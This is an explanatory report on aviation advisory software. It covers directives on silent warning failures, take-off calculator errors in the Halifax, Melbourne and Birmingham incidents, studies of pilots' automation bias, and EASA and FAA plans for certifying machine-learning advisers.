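In 2021 the FAA issued a directive on another silent failure, this time in the 737's cabin pressure warning. An airline had found that both switches that trigger the warning had failed on three aircraft without alerting the crews, and the failure rate was much higher than Boeing had first estimated. The FAA ordered tests at least every 2,000 flight hours and gave operators 90 days to do the first test on aircraft already past that interval. Operators had to replace failed switches before the aircraft flew again. The directive did not include a permanent redesign because the cause of the high failure rate was still unknown.

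An authority can order a new flight manual page within days because it requires no parts or software. This is a reasonable interim measure when crews can recognise the problem. It would have been little use for the pressure switches, because crews hear no warning either when the switches have failed or when cabin pressure is normal. Repeated testing was therefore the better interim measure.

### Correcting an app on a tablet

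Airworthiness directives apply to aircraft, engines, propellers and appliances. Under the US definition, an appliance is used in operating the aircraft and is installed in or attached to it. The FAA treats a tablet in a fixed mount as portable, although one could argue that it is "attached". A directive could order an airline to replace a defective mount, but a portable application is usually corrected through the operator.

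The FAA can still amend an airline's operations specifications, including its EFB authorisation. In Europe, the national authority can restrict an airline's approval or order safety measures. These powers apply to the airlines that the authority oversees, whereas a US airworthiness directive covers every affected aircraft on the US register.

After the Málaga incident, the airline emailed its pilots within eight days and disabled the multiple-runway function across its fleet the next month. Airbus recommended that other affected airlines disable it, and verified that a later series of the software did not have the fault. The AAIB does not report any order requiring the other airlines to act. The correction was much faster than fitting the new lights to the older 737s, but it depended on each airline following the recommendation.

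Version control then has to keep the faulty software off the tablets. In Europe, the EFB administrator is responsible for this. Anyone testing a revision of a performance calculator must check that it hasn't broken functions that worked before. The FAA expects crews to be able to confirm the versions of flight software and databases on their tablets before each flight. Operators should not update applications or databases during taxi or flight, except for live information such as weather.

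Under FAA guidance, an aircraft's minimum equipment list does not cover portable tablets, so the airline's procedures must deal with the loss of any application that crews need to meet the rules. EASA lets operators put these procedures in either the minimum equipment list or the operations manual.

Airlines also need to learn about faults. US airlines should collect reports of EFB problems through their safety management system, their formal process for identifying and controlling risks. European law requires pilots to report wrong performance data that endangered or could have endangered an aircraft, normally within 72 hours. Crews cannot report errors they do not notice, so EASA (2021), a revision of a 2016 bulletin, recommends searching recorded flight data for signs such as an unusually late lift-off.

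While checking how national authorities applied the rules, EASA also found that operators did not always test the accuracy of their calculators properly, especially where the manufacturer had replaced the flight manual's paper charts with certified software. EASA's *Conduct of Accuracy Tests for Type B Electronic Flight Bag Application* (2024) recommended that operators verify their tests and asked national authorities to check them. EASA did not consider the problem serious enough for a safety directive.

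The Joint Aviation Authorities, a European body that preceded EASA, published CJAA's *Recommendations on the use of EFB* (2006). It called for independent calculations of take-off data and for software that cleared critical performance data when a pilot shut down the EFB. EASA included both recommendations in its 2019 guidance.

EASA's *Take-off performance parameters and position errors* (2025) reports that incidents and accidents continued despite the bulletins, training material and new EFB rules. EASA therefore proposed requiring an on-board system that would alert crews to wrong take-off data or a wrong starting position. The requirement would apply to new large aeroplane designs and some existing designs still in production. Because the system would be installed equipment, EASA could correct its faults by airworthiness directive. Crews of models no longer in production would still have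 to rely on the cross-check.

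## How often crews catch wrong advice

The take-off cross-check relies on trained pilots noticing a wrong figure, and the "minor" grade depends on that cross-check. Nobody has reliably measured how often pilots do notice. Accident investigators mostly see the errors that crews missed, and simulator studies can only approximate an ordinary working day. But in both accidents and simulator studies, crews have missed discrepancies that look obvious afterwards.

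### Halifax, 2004: a weight from the previous flight

On 14 October 2004, an MK Airlines Boeing 747 freighter tried to take off from Halifax, Canada, with speeds and thrust suited to a much lighter aircraft. It ran off the runway, hit an earth bank and crashed, killing all seven crew. Fire destroyed the voice recording, so the Transportation Safety Board of Canada worked out the error from flight data. According to its *Aviation Investigation Report A04H0004*, the aircraft weighed about 354 tonnes, but the crew had probably used 240 tonnes, its take-off weight on the previous flight.

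The airline's laptop program had separate pages for take-off performance and for weight and balance. When a user opened the weight page and went back, the program replaced the planned weight on the performance page without alerting the user. A pilot could therefore enter 353 tonnes, look at the weight page and then calculate for 240 tonnes. The speed for raising the nose came out at about 130 knots instead of 162, and the program gave reduced thrust for a take-off that needed full thrust.

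The correct weight was above the limit of about 322 tonnes on the reduced-thrust page the crew were using, so the program would have shown a warning if they had entered it there. The old weight was low enough for the program to accept.

The airline's procedures included two checks that should have caught the error. The captain was supposed to re-enter the weight and repeat the calculation. Both pilots were also supposed to take approximate speeds from a printed chart, which gave 160 knots for raising the nose at 350 tonnes. The TSB concluded that the crew most likely skipped the second calculation and did not do the chart check. If they had written the correct weight beside the wrong speeds on their data card, later comparisons with the load sheet would have reassured them without revealing the error.

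Fatigue probably contributed. The first officer had woken at least 22 hours before the crash, although he may have napped. Pilots learned to use the laptop mostly by studying a 46-page manual by themselves, with no test. A shorter notice explained the automatic weight change in its instructions to loadmasters but not in those to pilots. The airline had also rejected a printed card that would have shown the weight used in the calculation.

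The TSB recommended that regulators require large aircraft to have a system that warns crews of inadequate take-off performance. Such a system could catch a wrong calculation even if nobody had checked it.

### Melbourne, 2009: one wrong digit

On 20 March 2009, the first officer of Emirates flight 407 typed 262.9 tonnes into a laptop instead of 362.9. The Airbus A340, with 275 people on board, struck its tail on the runway at Melbourne, ran off the end and hit a light and several antennas as it climbed away. The crew returned and landed safely.

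The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) had a voice recording and could interview the pilots, so the ATSB's *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011) gives a much fuller account of the missed checks:

| Opportunity to catch the error | What happened |
|---|---|
| First officer looks at the results | Thought the temperature used to reduce thrust "looked high", but became distracted before checking it |
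| Captain checks the laptop | Missed the wrong digit while other people were active in and around the cockpit |
| Pilots compare the laptop weight aloud with the weight in the aircraft's computer | They omitted this check |
| Pilots compare the aircraft's settings with the flight plan | The figures agreed because the first officer had copied the wrong results onto the plan |
| First officer reads out the weight on the plan | Said 326.9, then "corrected" it to 362.9 and changed the written figure |
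| Captain compares two values of the weight-dependent "green dot" speed | Accepted 265 knots, although the laptop had given 225 and the allowed difference was 2 |

The aircraft left the gate seven minutes early and carried two extra pilots to relieve the operating crew during the flight, so neither a lack of time nor a shortage of pilots explains these failures. The ATSB thought the extra pilots' presence had added to the distractions.

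The wrong figures also did not look unusual. In the previous two months, the four pilots had flown aircraft weighing between about 150 and 370 tonnes, and all four had seen similar take-off figures in an A340-500. The operating pilots said the numbers had become "just numbers". The captain said that, in his experience, the laptop was "always right".

Once the take-off began, the pilots had no instrument showing whether the aircraft was accelerating as planned. With correct settings, the aircraft would have reached 161 knots after 2,065 metres, but it had reached only 145 knots after 2,496 metres. All four pilots thought the acceleration felt normal for a heavy A340.

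The ATSB recommended that the FAA address crews' inability to detect poor acceleration. It also asked two industry bodies to help pilots who fly several aircraft types judge whether take-off figures are reasonable. Emirates introduced a second laptop so that each pilot could calculate separately, and added a box for the green dot speed to its flight plans.

### Birmingham, 2020: women counted as children

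On 21 July 2020, a TUI Boeing 737 left Birmingham, England, weighing 1,244 kg more than its load sheet stated. The load-sheet software had treated women titled "Miss" as children and assigned each 35 kg instead of 69 kg. Silicon UK's *Software Glitch Led To ‘Serious’ Tui Flight Incident* reports that the software was programmed in a country where "Miss" means a child and "Ms" an adult woman. At 34 kg per passenger, the difference equals the missing weight of about 37 women.

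Both pilots would have used the same wrong load sheet, but they could compare it with the flight plan, and they noticed that the two differed. According to Mentour Pilot's *INCIDENT*, the initial difference was 1,606 kg, and the pilots also noticed an unusually high number of children. They attributed smaller parts of the difference to taxi fuel and luggage estimates, and took off without discovering the fault.

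The wrong weight made little difference to this flight. Fear of Landing's *Weight and Balance* gives a calculated thrust setting of 88.3%, compared with 88.9% for the correct weight, and take-off speeds one knot too low. The crew had also allowed for a tailwind, but the air was calm, so the aircraft needed only 88.2% at its actual weight, slightly less than it had.

The AAIB concluded that the error had not compromised safety. Two other TUI flights that day had inaccurate load sheets for the same reason. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Boeing 737-8K5 (WL) G-TAWG, Tuesday 21 July 2020* records that the fix was an upgrade to the load-sheet system.

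The same fault could have caused a larger error with different passengers. On a hypothetical flight with 150 women titled "Miss", it would have understated the aircraft's weight by 5.1 tonnes. Crews have also missed larger errors with other causes. In December 2023, the crew of a Boeing 737 freighter at East Midlands Airport used the wrong load sheet and struck the tail on take-off. The AAIB (2024) found that the aircraft was about 10 tonnes heavier than the crew expected.

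### What incident counts leave out

After the Emirates 407 accident at Melbourne, the ATSB looked for other cases of wrong take-off data. It identified 31 accidents and incidents between January 1989 and June 2009, 20 of them outside Australia. The ATSB and a French study both found that errors arose in many different ways and that crews noticed the aircraft's poor performance late or not at all. In its report on the accident, the ATSB put the rate of serious events at one or more a year.

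Canada's TSB reviewed take-offs in which performance differed significantly from what was planned. Four of the aircraft were destroyed and 297 people died, according to its *Take-off Accidents*. In most cases, procedures failed to catch a data error, crews failed to recognise abnormal performance, or both.

These figures show that the errors happen and can kill, but not what proportion crews catch. A pilot who notices a wrong digit corrects it and carries on, usually without filing a report. The Emirates pilots said their airline's checks had caught laptop errors before. If crews caught 300 serious errors for every 31 that appeared in the ATSB's study, they would have caught about 91%. If they caught 30,000, the figure would be 99.9%, but the incident count would be the same.

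Errors that crews miss can also stay hidden if they do no harm, so incident counts leave out both successful checks and many failures.

In 2004, Matthew Thomas and colleagues sat in the cockpit on ordinary airline flights and counted errors, whether or not the pilots reported them. They found that crews detected fewer than half of their own errors. Checklists and similar defences caught only 0.8%. The other pilot was more likely to notice an error than the pilot who made it, which supports having a second pilot check. But the study covered errors of every kind, including trivial ones, so its detection rate may not apply to take-off calculations.

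### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to stop checking for problems because it reports none, even when other evidence shows the aid is wrong. Experimenters distinguish between omission errors, in which a person misses a problem the aid did not report, and commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence.

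Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 in which 80 students flew a simple simulator. Half had a computer aid and half had only instruments, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The researchers told everyone that the instruments were completely reliable, and told those with the aid that it was highly reliable but could be wrong.

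Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the events that the aid was set up to miss, compared with 59% for students who had it. When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed them about 65% of the time, even though the instruments showed that the instructions were wrong. Having the aid made students less likely to catch errors by reading the instruments.

The aid also had benefits. *Automation*, a study that compared the same events with and without an aid, found modestly better performance with the aid when it made no error. Whether an aid improves results overall therefore depends on how often it is right. Suppose that people respond correctly to 99% of events when the aid works, an invented figure, and use the 59% and 97% from the student experiment. If *r* is the proportion of events the aid handles correctly, it breaks even when:

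0.99*r* + 0.59(1 − *r*) = 0.97, so *r* = 0.95

The aid would have to be right 95% of the time to match people working without it. That figure gives every missed event equal weight, but a rare failure that destroys an aircraft matters far more than several small improvements.

Airline pilots also showed automation bias. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 pilots who flew aircraft with electronic displays. The pilots missed about 55% of the flight-related automation failures. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut down the engine, although other indications were normal. Some later remembered warning signs that had not been there. Pilots' accounts of real incidents may contain similar mistakes.

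The researchers told some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt personally accountable checked more often and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after the experiment, and careful pilots may have been more likely to describe themselves as accountable. In a later experiment, holding students accountable for accuracy or overall performance reduced errors.

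In 2001, Mosier and colleagues compared two-pilot airline crews with pilots flying alone and found that automation bias persisted in the crews. Neither training about the bias nor on-screen prompts to verify information had a measurable effect. These results give regulators little support for using training to justify a lower severity grade, although one experiment cannot rule out that better training would work.

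The form of the advice also seems to matter. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches in icing conditions. One group had no aid, another had a display of where ice was forming, and a third had a display of recommended actions. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if the display recommended actions. This supports limiting the engine aid in the earlier example to showing evidence without naming the faulty engine.

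A later simulator study looked at what 16 pilots did after they noticed a failed instrument. Stephen Casner, who led the work, told Inside Science that the pilots were good at noticing problems but less good at troubleshooting them. Similarly, the Birmingham crew saw that the weights differed but did not find out why.

People in a simulator may be more suspicious than pilots on a normal flight, or less careful because no lives are at risk, so real detection rates could be higher or lower than in all these experiments.

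### Accidents that advisory tools prevent

Advisory tools also catch human errors. Collision and terrain warnings, in particular, can alert crews to dangers they have missed completely.

Safety studies estimate that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of three to five. These estimates come largely from models of aircraft encounters, and the benefit is smaller when pilots do not follow its advice correctly.

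For terrain warnings, the historical record gives a rougher estimate. Before ground proximity warning systems, the predecessors of today's terrain warnings, large passenger aircraft had about 3.5 fatal accidents a year in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground. By the mid-1970s, as airlines began to install the equipment, the figure had fallen to about two, a drop of more than 40%. The warnings may not have caused all of that drop, because airlines and air traffic control were making other improvements at the same time.

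Warning systems can be useful even if pilots don't catch wrong advice. A terrain warning helps because the crew respond immediately, and a false one usually leads to an unnecessary climb. But a take-off calculator that gives too low a speed can leave the aircraft without enough runway. The success of warning systems is therefore good evidence for installing them, but little evidence of whether pilots would notice a bad calculation.

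### Gross-error checks and better interfaces

The cross-check, the regulators' main safeguard for take-off calculators, would have caught the error at Halifax, where the printed chart and the laptop differed by about 30 knots. It would also have caught the error at Melbourne if the captain had acted on the 40-knot difference in green dot speed. It would not have caught the one-knot error at Birmingham, but an error that small matters much less.

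The check's weakness is that crews have to do it properly on every flight, including when they are tired or interrupted. The ATSB noted that the Melbourne crew's procedures called for three weight comparisons close together, which may have made some of them seem redundant.

In 2004, US and European interface guidance already called for tablet and laptop software to minimise crew errors and help pilots identify them. MK Airlines had a copy of the guidance, but nobody had made sure that the airline met it, and Ghana's aviation authority, which oversaw the airline, had no record of approving the laptop program.

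After Melbourne, the ATSB suggested requiring pilots to enter the aircraft's weight without fuel, the fuel weight and the total, so that the program could check that the figures added up. A single wrong digit in the total would produce an error message. The check would not have helped at Birmingham, because the wrong passenger weight would have been in both the weight without fuel and the total.

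Airbus developed another check, which compares the entered take-off speeds with limits that the aircraft calculates from its own weight figure. In a simulation using the Melbourne data, the check displayed a message about the discrepancy. Software could make this comparison, which the pilots had missed, because the aircraft's computer had the correct weight throughout that flight.

### Monitoring the take-off itself

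A take-off performance monitor would give crews another chance to catch an error that every check on the ground had missed. It measures the aircraft's acceleration and compares it with the rate the aircraft needs.

The Halifax flight shows why this could work. The engines produced about the same thrust as on the previous take-off, but the aircraft was much heavier. Ignoring drag and friction, acceleration is thrust divided by mass, so the new acceleration as a share of the old one was roughly:

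240 ÷ 354 ≈ 0.68

The aircraft accelerated about a third more slowly than on the previous take-off and took 13 seconds longer to reach 130 knots. An instrument could have detected that difference well before the end of the runway.

Pilots find take-off acceleration much harder to judge by feel, because it varies so much between normal flights. Before the Melbourne accident, the A340 involved had peaked at 0.317 g on one take-off and 0.176 g on another, although it was only 8% heavier on the second. It reached 0.125 g on the accident flight.

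Canada's regulator, Transport Canada, agreed in 2006 that a monitor could improve safety, but said it could not require equipment that did not exist. A project team reviewed the technology and proposed flight research, but the work stopped in 2009 for lack of money. By 2012 Transport Canada had decided to leave development to industry. The FAA told the ATSB in 2011 that it had previously considered such systems more problematic than "reliance on adequate airmanship", but was willing to look at new information.

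That position was hard to reconcile with what happened at Melbourne, where four qualified pilots did not feel anything wrong. But the technical objections to an alarm were serious. A false alarm could lead a crew to stop at high speed when they could have taken off safely, and a late one might leave them unable to stop or take off safely.

EUROCAE and RTCA have been writing a performance standard that would let manufacturers seek approval for the kind of monitoring equipment that EASA proposed in 2025 to require. They aimed to publish it in September 2026. The TSB (2026) nevertheless closed its recommendation in March 2026, almost 20 years after making it, because it considered further progress unlikely. It rated the response "Satisfactory in Part" and the remaining risk as low, but accepted that existing defences had not eliminated the danger.

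### When checking works

Pilots can catch wrong advice only if they have an independent source to check it against, they have enough time to check, and the discrepancy is large enough to notice. TCAS instructions do not leave enough time for this check.

All three conditions can be present and the check can still fail:

| Case | Independent source | Discrepancy | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
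| Halifax | Printed speed chart | About 30 knots | Did not use the chart |
| Melbourne | Aircraft's own computer | 40 knots in green dot speed | Accepted the figure |
| Birmingham | Flight plan | 1,606 kg and an unusual number of children | Noticed it but did not find the cause |

In each case, the crews had time to check the advice. This sample is biased towards failure because successful checks rarely lead to an investigation. The student experiment avoids that bias. Under the same conditions, students with reliable instruments and no aid responded correctly 97% of the time. Students with the aid had the same instruments but used them less.

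An applicant who wants credit for human checking therefore needs to show more than that pilots could detect an error. The evidence should come from crews who have used the tool long enough to trust it, tested with realistic interruptions and plausible wrong outputs. Where software can make the comparison, as Airbus's software did with the Melbourne figures, having it alert the crew is safer than relying on them to spot the difference.

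## EASA and FAA rules for machine-learning advisers

The software standard DO-178C works best when people have written the logic. In machine learning, engineers collect examples and run a training program that adjusts a model until its outputs fit the examples. The model may give better advice than hand-written rules would, but no document explains why the model gives each piece of advice. Neither EASA nor the FAA has finished its rules for such tools. EASA is writing a general framework first, while the FAA agrees on requirements with applicants project by project.

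One possible tool would warn pilots that their approach is likely to be unstable. An approach is unstable if the aircraft is too fast, too high or not yet set up for landing when it reaches a certain height, often 1,000 feet. Airlines normally require the crew to abandon the landing and climb away. A model trained on recorded flights could predict an unstable approach several miles earlier, while the crew still have time to slow down.

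SafeTeam, a European research project, studied how regulators could certify digital assistants, including one that predicts unstable approaches. According to Innaxis, a project partner, the regulatory work began in February 2023 with a workshop for participants from Innaxis, EASA, Spain's aviation authority and CAA International, the consultancy arm of the UK regulator. The partners expected probabilistic predictions to lead to new liability models, regulations and ways of assessing risk.

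### Why a trained model does not fit DO-178C

A conventional predictor might follow the rule "warn if the aircraft is more than 20 knots too fast at 1,500 feet". A reviewer can trace that requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. A neural network has no such rule in its code. It multiplies inputs such as speed and height by numbers called weights, combines the results and repeats the process through several layers. Suppose one weight on airspeed is 0.62. The training program set that value because it helped the predictions fit the recorded approaches, so a reviewer cannot trace the choice of 0.62 rather than 0.58 to a requirement.

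The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, accepts that machine learning breaks the links between requirements and implementation. Engineers cannot trace a network's thousands of weights to the aircraft's requirements, although they can still trace the code that runs the network to a description of it.

Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercise, stops being useful too. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage. Testing one ordinary approach to one airport could give full coverage and reveal almost nothing about how the predictor handles other approaches.

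Running a model on the aircraft's computer can also change its results. Engineers train models on powerful machines, then convert them to run on much smaller ones, which can round numbers differently. If the predictor warns at a risk of 0.5 or higher, a rounding difference that turns 0.501 into 0.499 removes the warning.

Once training stops and a machine-learning model's weights are fixed, the same input gives the same answer. But it is hard to know whether the answers are good enough for inputs that nobody has tried.

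### EASA's levels: who makes the decision

EASA first classifies an AI system by how much authority it has. EASA (2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, describes four levels. Two lay summaries of EASA's documents, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) and 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, explain the sublevels. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

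| Level | What the AI does | Who decides | Approach aid at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information in the background, with no direct user | No link to a decision | Sorts recorded approaches overnight |
| 1A | Adds to what the user perceives | Human | Shows the risk of an unstable approach |
| 1B | Helps the user choose an action | Human | Recommends slowing down or going around |
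| 2A | Acts to help the user reach a goal | AI, as the human directs | Uses the speed brakes to reach a speed the crew have set |
| 2B | Works with the user towards a shared goal | AI, under human supervision | Manages the descent jointly with the crew |
| 3A | Has full authority | AI, with a human who can step in when alerted | Flies the approach with remote oversight |
| 3B | Has full authority | AI alone | Flies the approach with no human involved |

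Advisory software that crews use directly belongs in Levels 1A and 1B. A system moves to Level 2 when it can carry out an action itself, even if the pilot can override it at any moment.

EASA considers the severity of failures separately from the level, as it does for conventional systems, because the level does not show how much harm an error could do. An aid that identifies a failed engine is only Level 1B, but if it names the wrong engine, following its advice could be catastrophic.

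The level also does not show how free the pilot is to disagree. A pilot who has five seconds to respond to an instruction formally makes the decision, but has no time to check the instruction. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and expects applicants to show that the human's role is realistic.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA replaces the parts of development assurance that do not work for trained models with learning assurance. The applicant shows, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The model must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to cases outside its training data and be robust to disturbed inputs.

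Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down one side and testing up the other. In a joint project in 2020, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean adapted the V into a W. The first half covers the data and the training, and the second covers the software that runs on the aircraft. For the approach predictor, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The engineers define what the predictor must do, how well it must do it and in what conditions.
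2. They collect recorded approaches, label each one stable or unstable, and look for errors and gaps. They then divide the data into separate sets for training, for tuning the model and for the final test.
3. They train the model on the ground, recording the data, software and settings so that an auditor can find out how they produced a particular version.
4. They measure its performance on the test set, and check how it responds to noisy, missing or slightly altered inputs.
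5. They convert the model for the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse. Ordinary software and hardware standards still apply to this stage.
6. They test the converted model on that computer, then check the complete system against the original requirements.

After approval, the company monitors the predictor in service and keeps data for investigators. If it retrains the model on new flights, the new version needs its own assurance.

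Even the first step is harder than it looks, because a poor choice of measure can make a useless model look good. Suppose that 3% of approaches are unstable, and that the predictor catches 90% of these but also gives false warnings on 5% of stable approaches. All three figures are invented. In 10,000 approaches:

| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| 300 unstable approaches | 270 | 30 |
| 9,700 stable approaches | 485 | 9,215 |

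The predictor is right 94.9% of the time, but a useless program that never gave a warning would be right 97% of the time. Only 270 of the predictor's 755 warnings, or 36%, would be correct. Pilots who get nearly two false warnings for every true one may learn to ignore them all, as some have done with terrain warnings.

The fourth step includes an objective that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe as calling for measurable limits on how badly a model might generalise. A standard statistical bound shows what a test can establish. If the engineers test a finished model on *n* independent approaches from the same conditions as real service, they can be 95% confident that its true error rate exceeds the measured rate by no more than:

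√(ln 20 ÷ 2*n*)

For 10,000 approaches, this margin is 1.2 percentage points, so an error rate of 5.1% in the test could be as high as 6.3% in service. The margin is small enough to compare two predictors, but far too large to show that a model meets the probabilities of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁷ that the agencies use for major and hazardous failures. Even if the model made no errors, the engineers would need about 300,000 independent test approaches to show, with the same confidence, that it erred less than once in 100,000.

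The condition about real service is the weak point, because approaches flown by the same crews into the same few airports are not fully independent, and the next airport on the network may differ from those.

### The operational design domain

EASA handles that difference by making the applicant declare the conditions that the machine-learning component is built to handle, called its operational design domain (ODD). The operational domain is the broader set of conditions that the whole system is built to handle. For the predictor, the ODD might specify the aircraft type, approach angle, wind, airport elevation and quality of the sensor data.

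The operational design domain (ODD) partly replaces traceability. Engineers cannot trace a given warning to a requirement, but they can check whether the aircraft was within the conditions that the data covered. If the company trained the model only on the usual three-degree approaches, a steep approach into London City is outside the domain, and the system should tell the crew that no prediction is available.

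The data has to cover combinations of conditions as well as each condition separately. It may include heavy aircraft and strong tailwinds but no heavy aircraft in a strong tailwind. If engineers divide ten conditions into five bands each, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. A million recorded approaches could cover at most about a tenth of them. Many combinations would be impossible or harmless, so the engineers have to justify their choice of which ones matter.

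The operational design domain (ODD) is a key part of the developer's argument, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about real operations into evidence about a model, and no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use. Two companies could therefore declare similar domains and test them very differently.

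### Explaining the advice to the crew

EASA distinguishes two kinds of explanation. Engineers and investigators need technical detail about how the model produces its results. Pilots need operational explainability, which means understandable, relevant information in the right amount at the right time.

The alert "Unstable approach likely: 83%" gives a pilot very little information. "Unstable approach likely: 25 knots fast at five miles" is more useful if speed actually drove the prediction, because the pilot can check the airspeed indicator. Methods that explain a network after the fact can also be wrong, and a believable reason attached to bad advice may make the crew more likely to follow it.

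In the simulator studies, pilots often followed wrong advice even when they could have checked it. An applicant should therefore test explanations on crews who receive wrong advice, as well as asking pilots whether the explanations are clear.

The FAA holds that designers should use existing human factors methods to address how people use automation, unless AI introduces a risk that other automation does not. EASA gives the subject its own set of objectives, which makes it harder for an applicant to overlook.

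### How critical a trained model's job can be

Both agencies want the first trained models to do jobs in which an error has limited consequences.

| Text | Limit |
|---|---|
| EASA's initial policy, under its concept papers | No machine-learning items at DAL A or B |
| EASA's 2025 proposal | No systems whose failure could be catastrophic |
| First edition of the joint industry standard | DAL C and D only |
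| FAA Roadmap | Start with less critical functions, such as those whose failure is minor, and move up with experience |

The engine aid from the earlier example would probably start at level B, so a machine-learning version would be outside EASA's initial policy even though the pilots make every decision. The approach predictor is more likely to fall within the policy, because if it misses an unstable approach, the crew still have to check speed, height and configuration at the usual point. A manufacturer could argue that such a failure should be classified as minor or major, provided that crews did not stop making that check.

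The applicant also can't lower the level by describing the model as a small part of a larger system. EASA expects the machine-learning part to meet the full rigour of its assigned level.

The 2025 proposal may be a little less strict than the initial policy. 120magl's summary of its exclusions lists catastrophic failures, systems that keep learning in service, and hybrid AI with a high safety impact, but does not list hazardous failures.

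### What Issue 3 would add

EASA uses concept papers to describe what it expects until formal rules exist. The papers are not binding, but EASA can apply them to a certification project through special conditions. Issue 2, published in March 2024, covers only machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. Its examples include a system that suggests radio frequencies to pilots and one that gives visual guidance for landing.

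Proposed Issue 3 has a much wider scope. EASA (2026) added Level 3, along with reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (which draws conclusions from a store of explicit knowledge). According to mefby's account of the opening chapters, the draft also covers large language models. It would allow off-the-shelf models, including language models, under strict limits on criticality and with careful evaluation of their performance. This is a significant concession because a company that buys a finished model usually can't examine the data and training that learning assurance covers.

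Another idea in the draft is to give credit for service experience, including "shadow operations". The approach predictor could run on ordinary flights without showing its output to the crew, and engineers could compare its predictions with what happened. This would provide realistic data at little risk, but simulator trials would still be necessary to show how pilots respond to the warnings.

The most controversial idea is probably "net safety benefit". A normal safety assessment covers the effects of a system's failures but not the accidents the system prevents. Under the draft, an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one lower than otherwise required. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or take the level below a set minimum, and an EASA governance board would judge each case.

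There is a good argument for requiring less proof that a runway-overrun predictor is safe. If the predictor prevents many overruns and causes very few, more people will die if regulators demand so much proof that nobody can afford to sell it. The FAA reasoned similarly about optional safety equipment in light aircraft.

The argument depends on measuring the benefit before the system has been widely used. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the predictor prevents 20 unstable landings in 100,000 approaches but leads tired crews to miss five others that they would have caught without it. The net benefit is 15, but a shadow trial would show none of the five misses, because its crews never relied on the predictor. The company would therefore overestimate the benefit when asking for permission to do less assurance work.

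### The European timetable and the AI Act

| Text | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | March 2024 | Guidance, already usable in projects |
| NPA 2025-07, the first formal proposal | 10 November 2025 | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA had still to respond in September |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | 3 June 2026 | Draft; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| Second formal proposal | Planned for 2026 | Still to come in September |

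EASA's notice of proposed amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a formal draft of a rule change, contains general specifications for AI at Levels 1 and 2. It covers both supervised and unsupervised learning. Supervised learning trains a model on examples labelled with the right answers, such as landing approaches marked stable or unstable, while unsupervised learning looks for patterns in unlabelled data. EASA left generative AI, which includes language models, for later.

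An avionics company or an airline cannot yet tell from the general specifications which existing rule has changed. The second NPA is supposed to connect those specifications to each area of aviation. In its announcement, reprinted in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, EASA promised that proposal in 2026. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) still described it as a future step.

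The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is the reason for much of this work. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, covering risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

These requirements reach aircraft equipment indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amends aviation's Basic Regulation so that the European Commission must take them into account when it adopts certain aviation rules. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), written while the Act was still a draft, identified these as the rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. A predictor installed in an airliner would come under the airworthiness rules, but the same predictor on a tablet would come under the air operations rules, which are not among those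 identified.

EASA intends to cover tablets and other operational uses. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the project, lists the air operations regulation among 17 regulations and frameworks that the agency plans to amend.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems. The Act's dates matter less for cockpit software than for most products, because manufacturers will have to comply when the aviation rules change. A delay to the Act might still reduce the pressure on EASA to finish those changes.

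### The FAA's project-by-project approach

The FAA wrote its Roadmap after an advisory committee recommended in 2022 that it give the industry a clearer direction. The document has seven principles:

- Work within existing aviation rules and processes unless they prove inadequate.
- Concentrate on safety, and leave wider social questions to others.
- Treat AI as a computer or an algorithm, not as a person.
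- Separate AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in service.
- Introduce it in steps.
- Gain experience where the risk is lower, such as in experimental aircraft and small drones.
- Use industry standards where they are suitable.

The first principle has the largest practical effect. The FAA expects the existing design rules to be adequate for a model with fixed weights, just as they were when software first entered cockpits. But it lacks an accepted way of showing that a model complies. It thinks new regulations may be necessary for systems that continue to learn in service.

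The third principle makes the designer responsible for what the system does. The FAA writes that AI "cannot be a copilot", because a pilot who thinks of it as a colleague may expect it to fail as a colleague would. EASA, by contrast, describes Level 2B as human-AI teaming. Both agencies hold people accountable, so the difference is partly in wording, but the FAA's concern that such wording can mislead pilots is reasonable.

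The FAA also cites the collision avoidance system ACAS X as an existing use of machine learning. That broadens the term considerably, because ACAS X uses fixed tables in which engineers can look up its advice for any situation.

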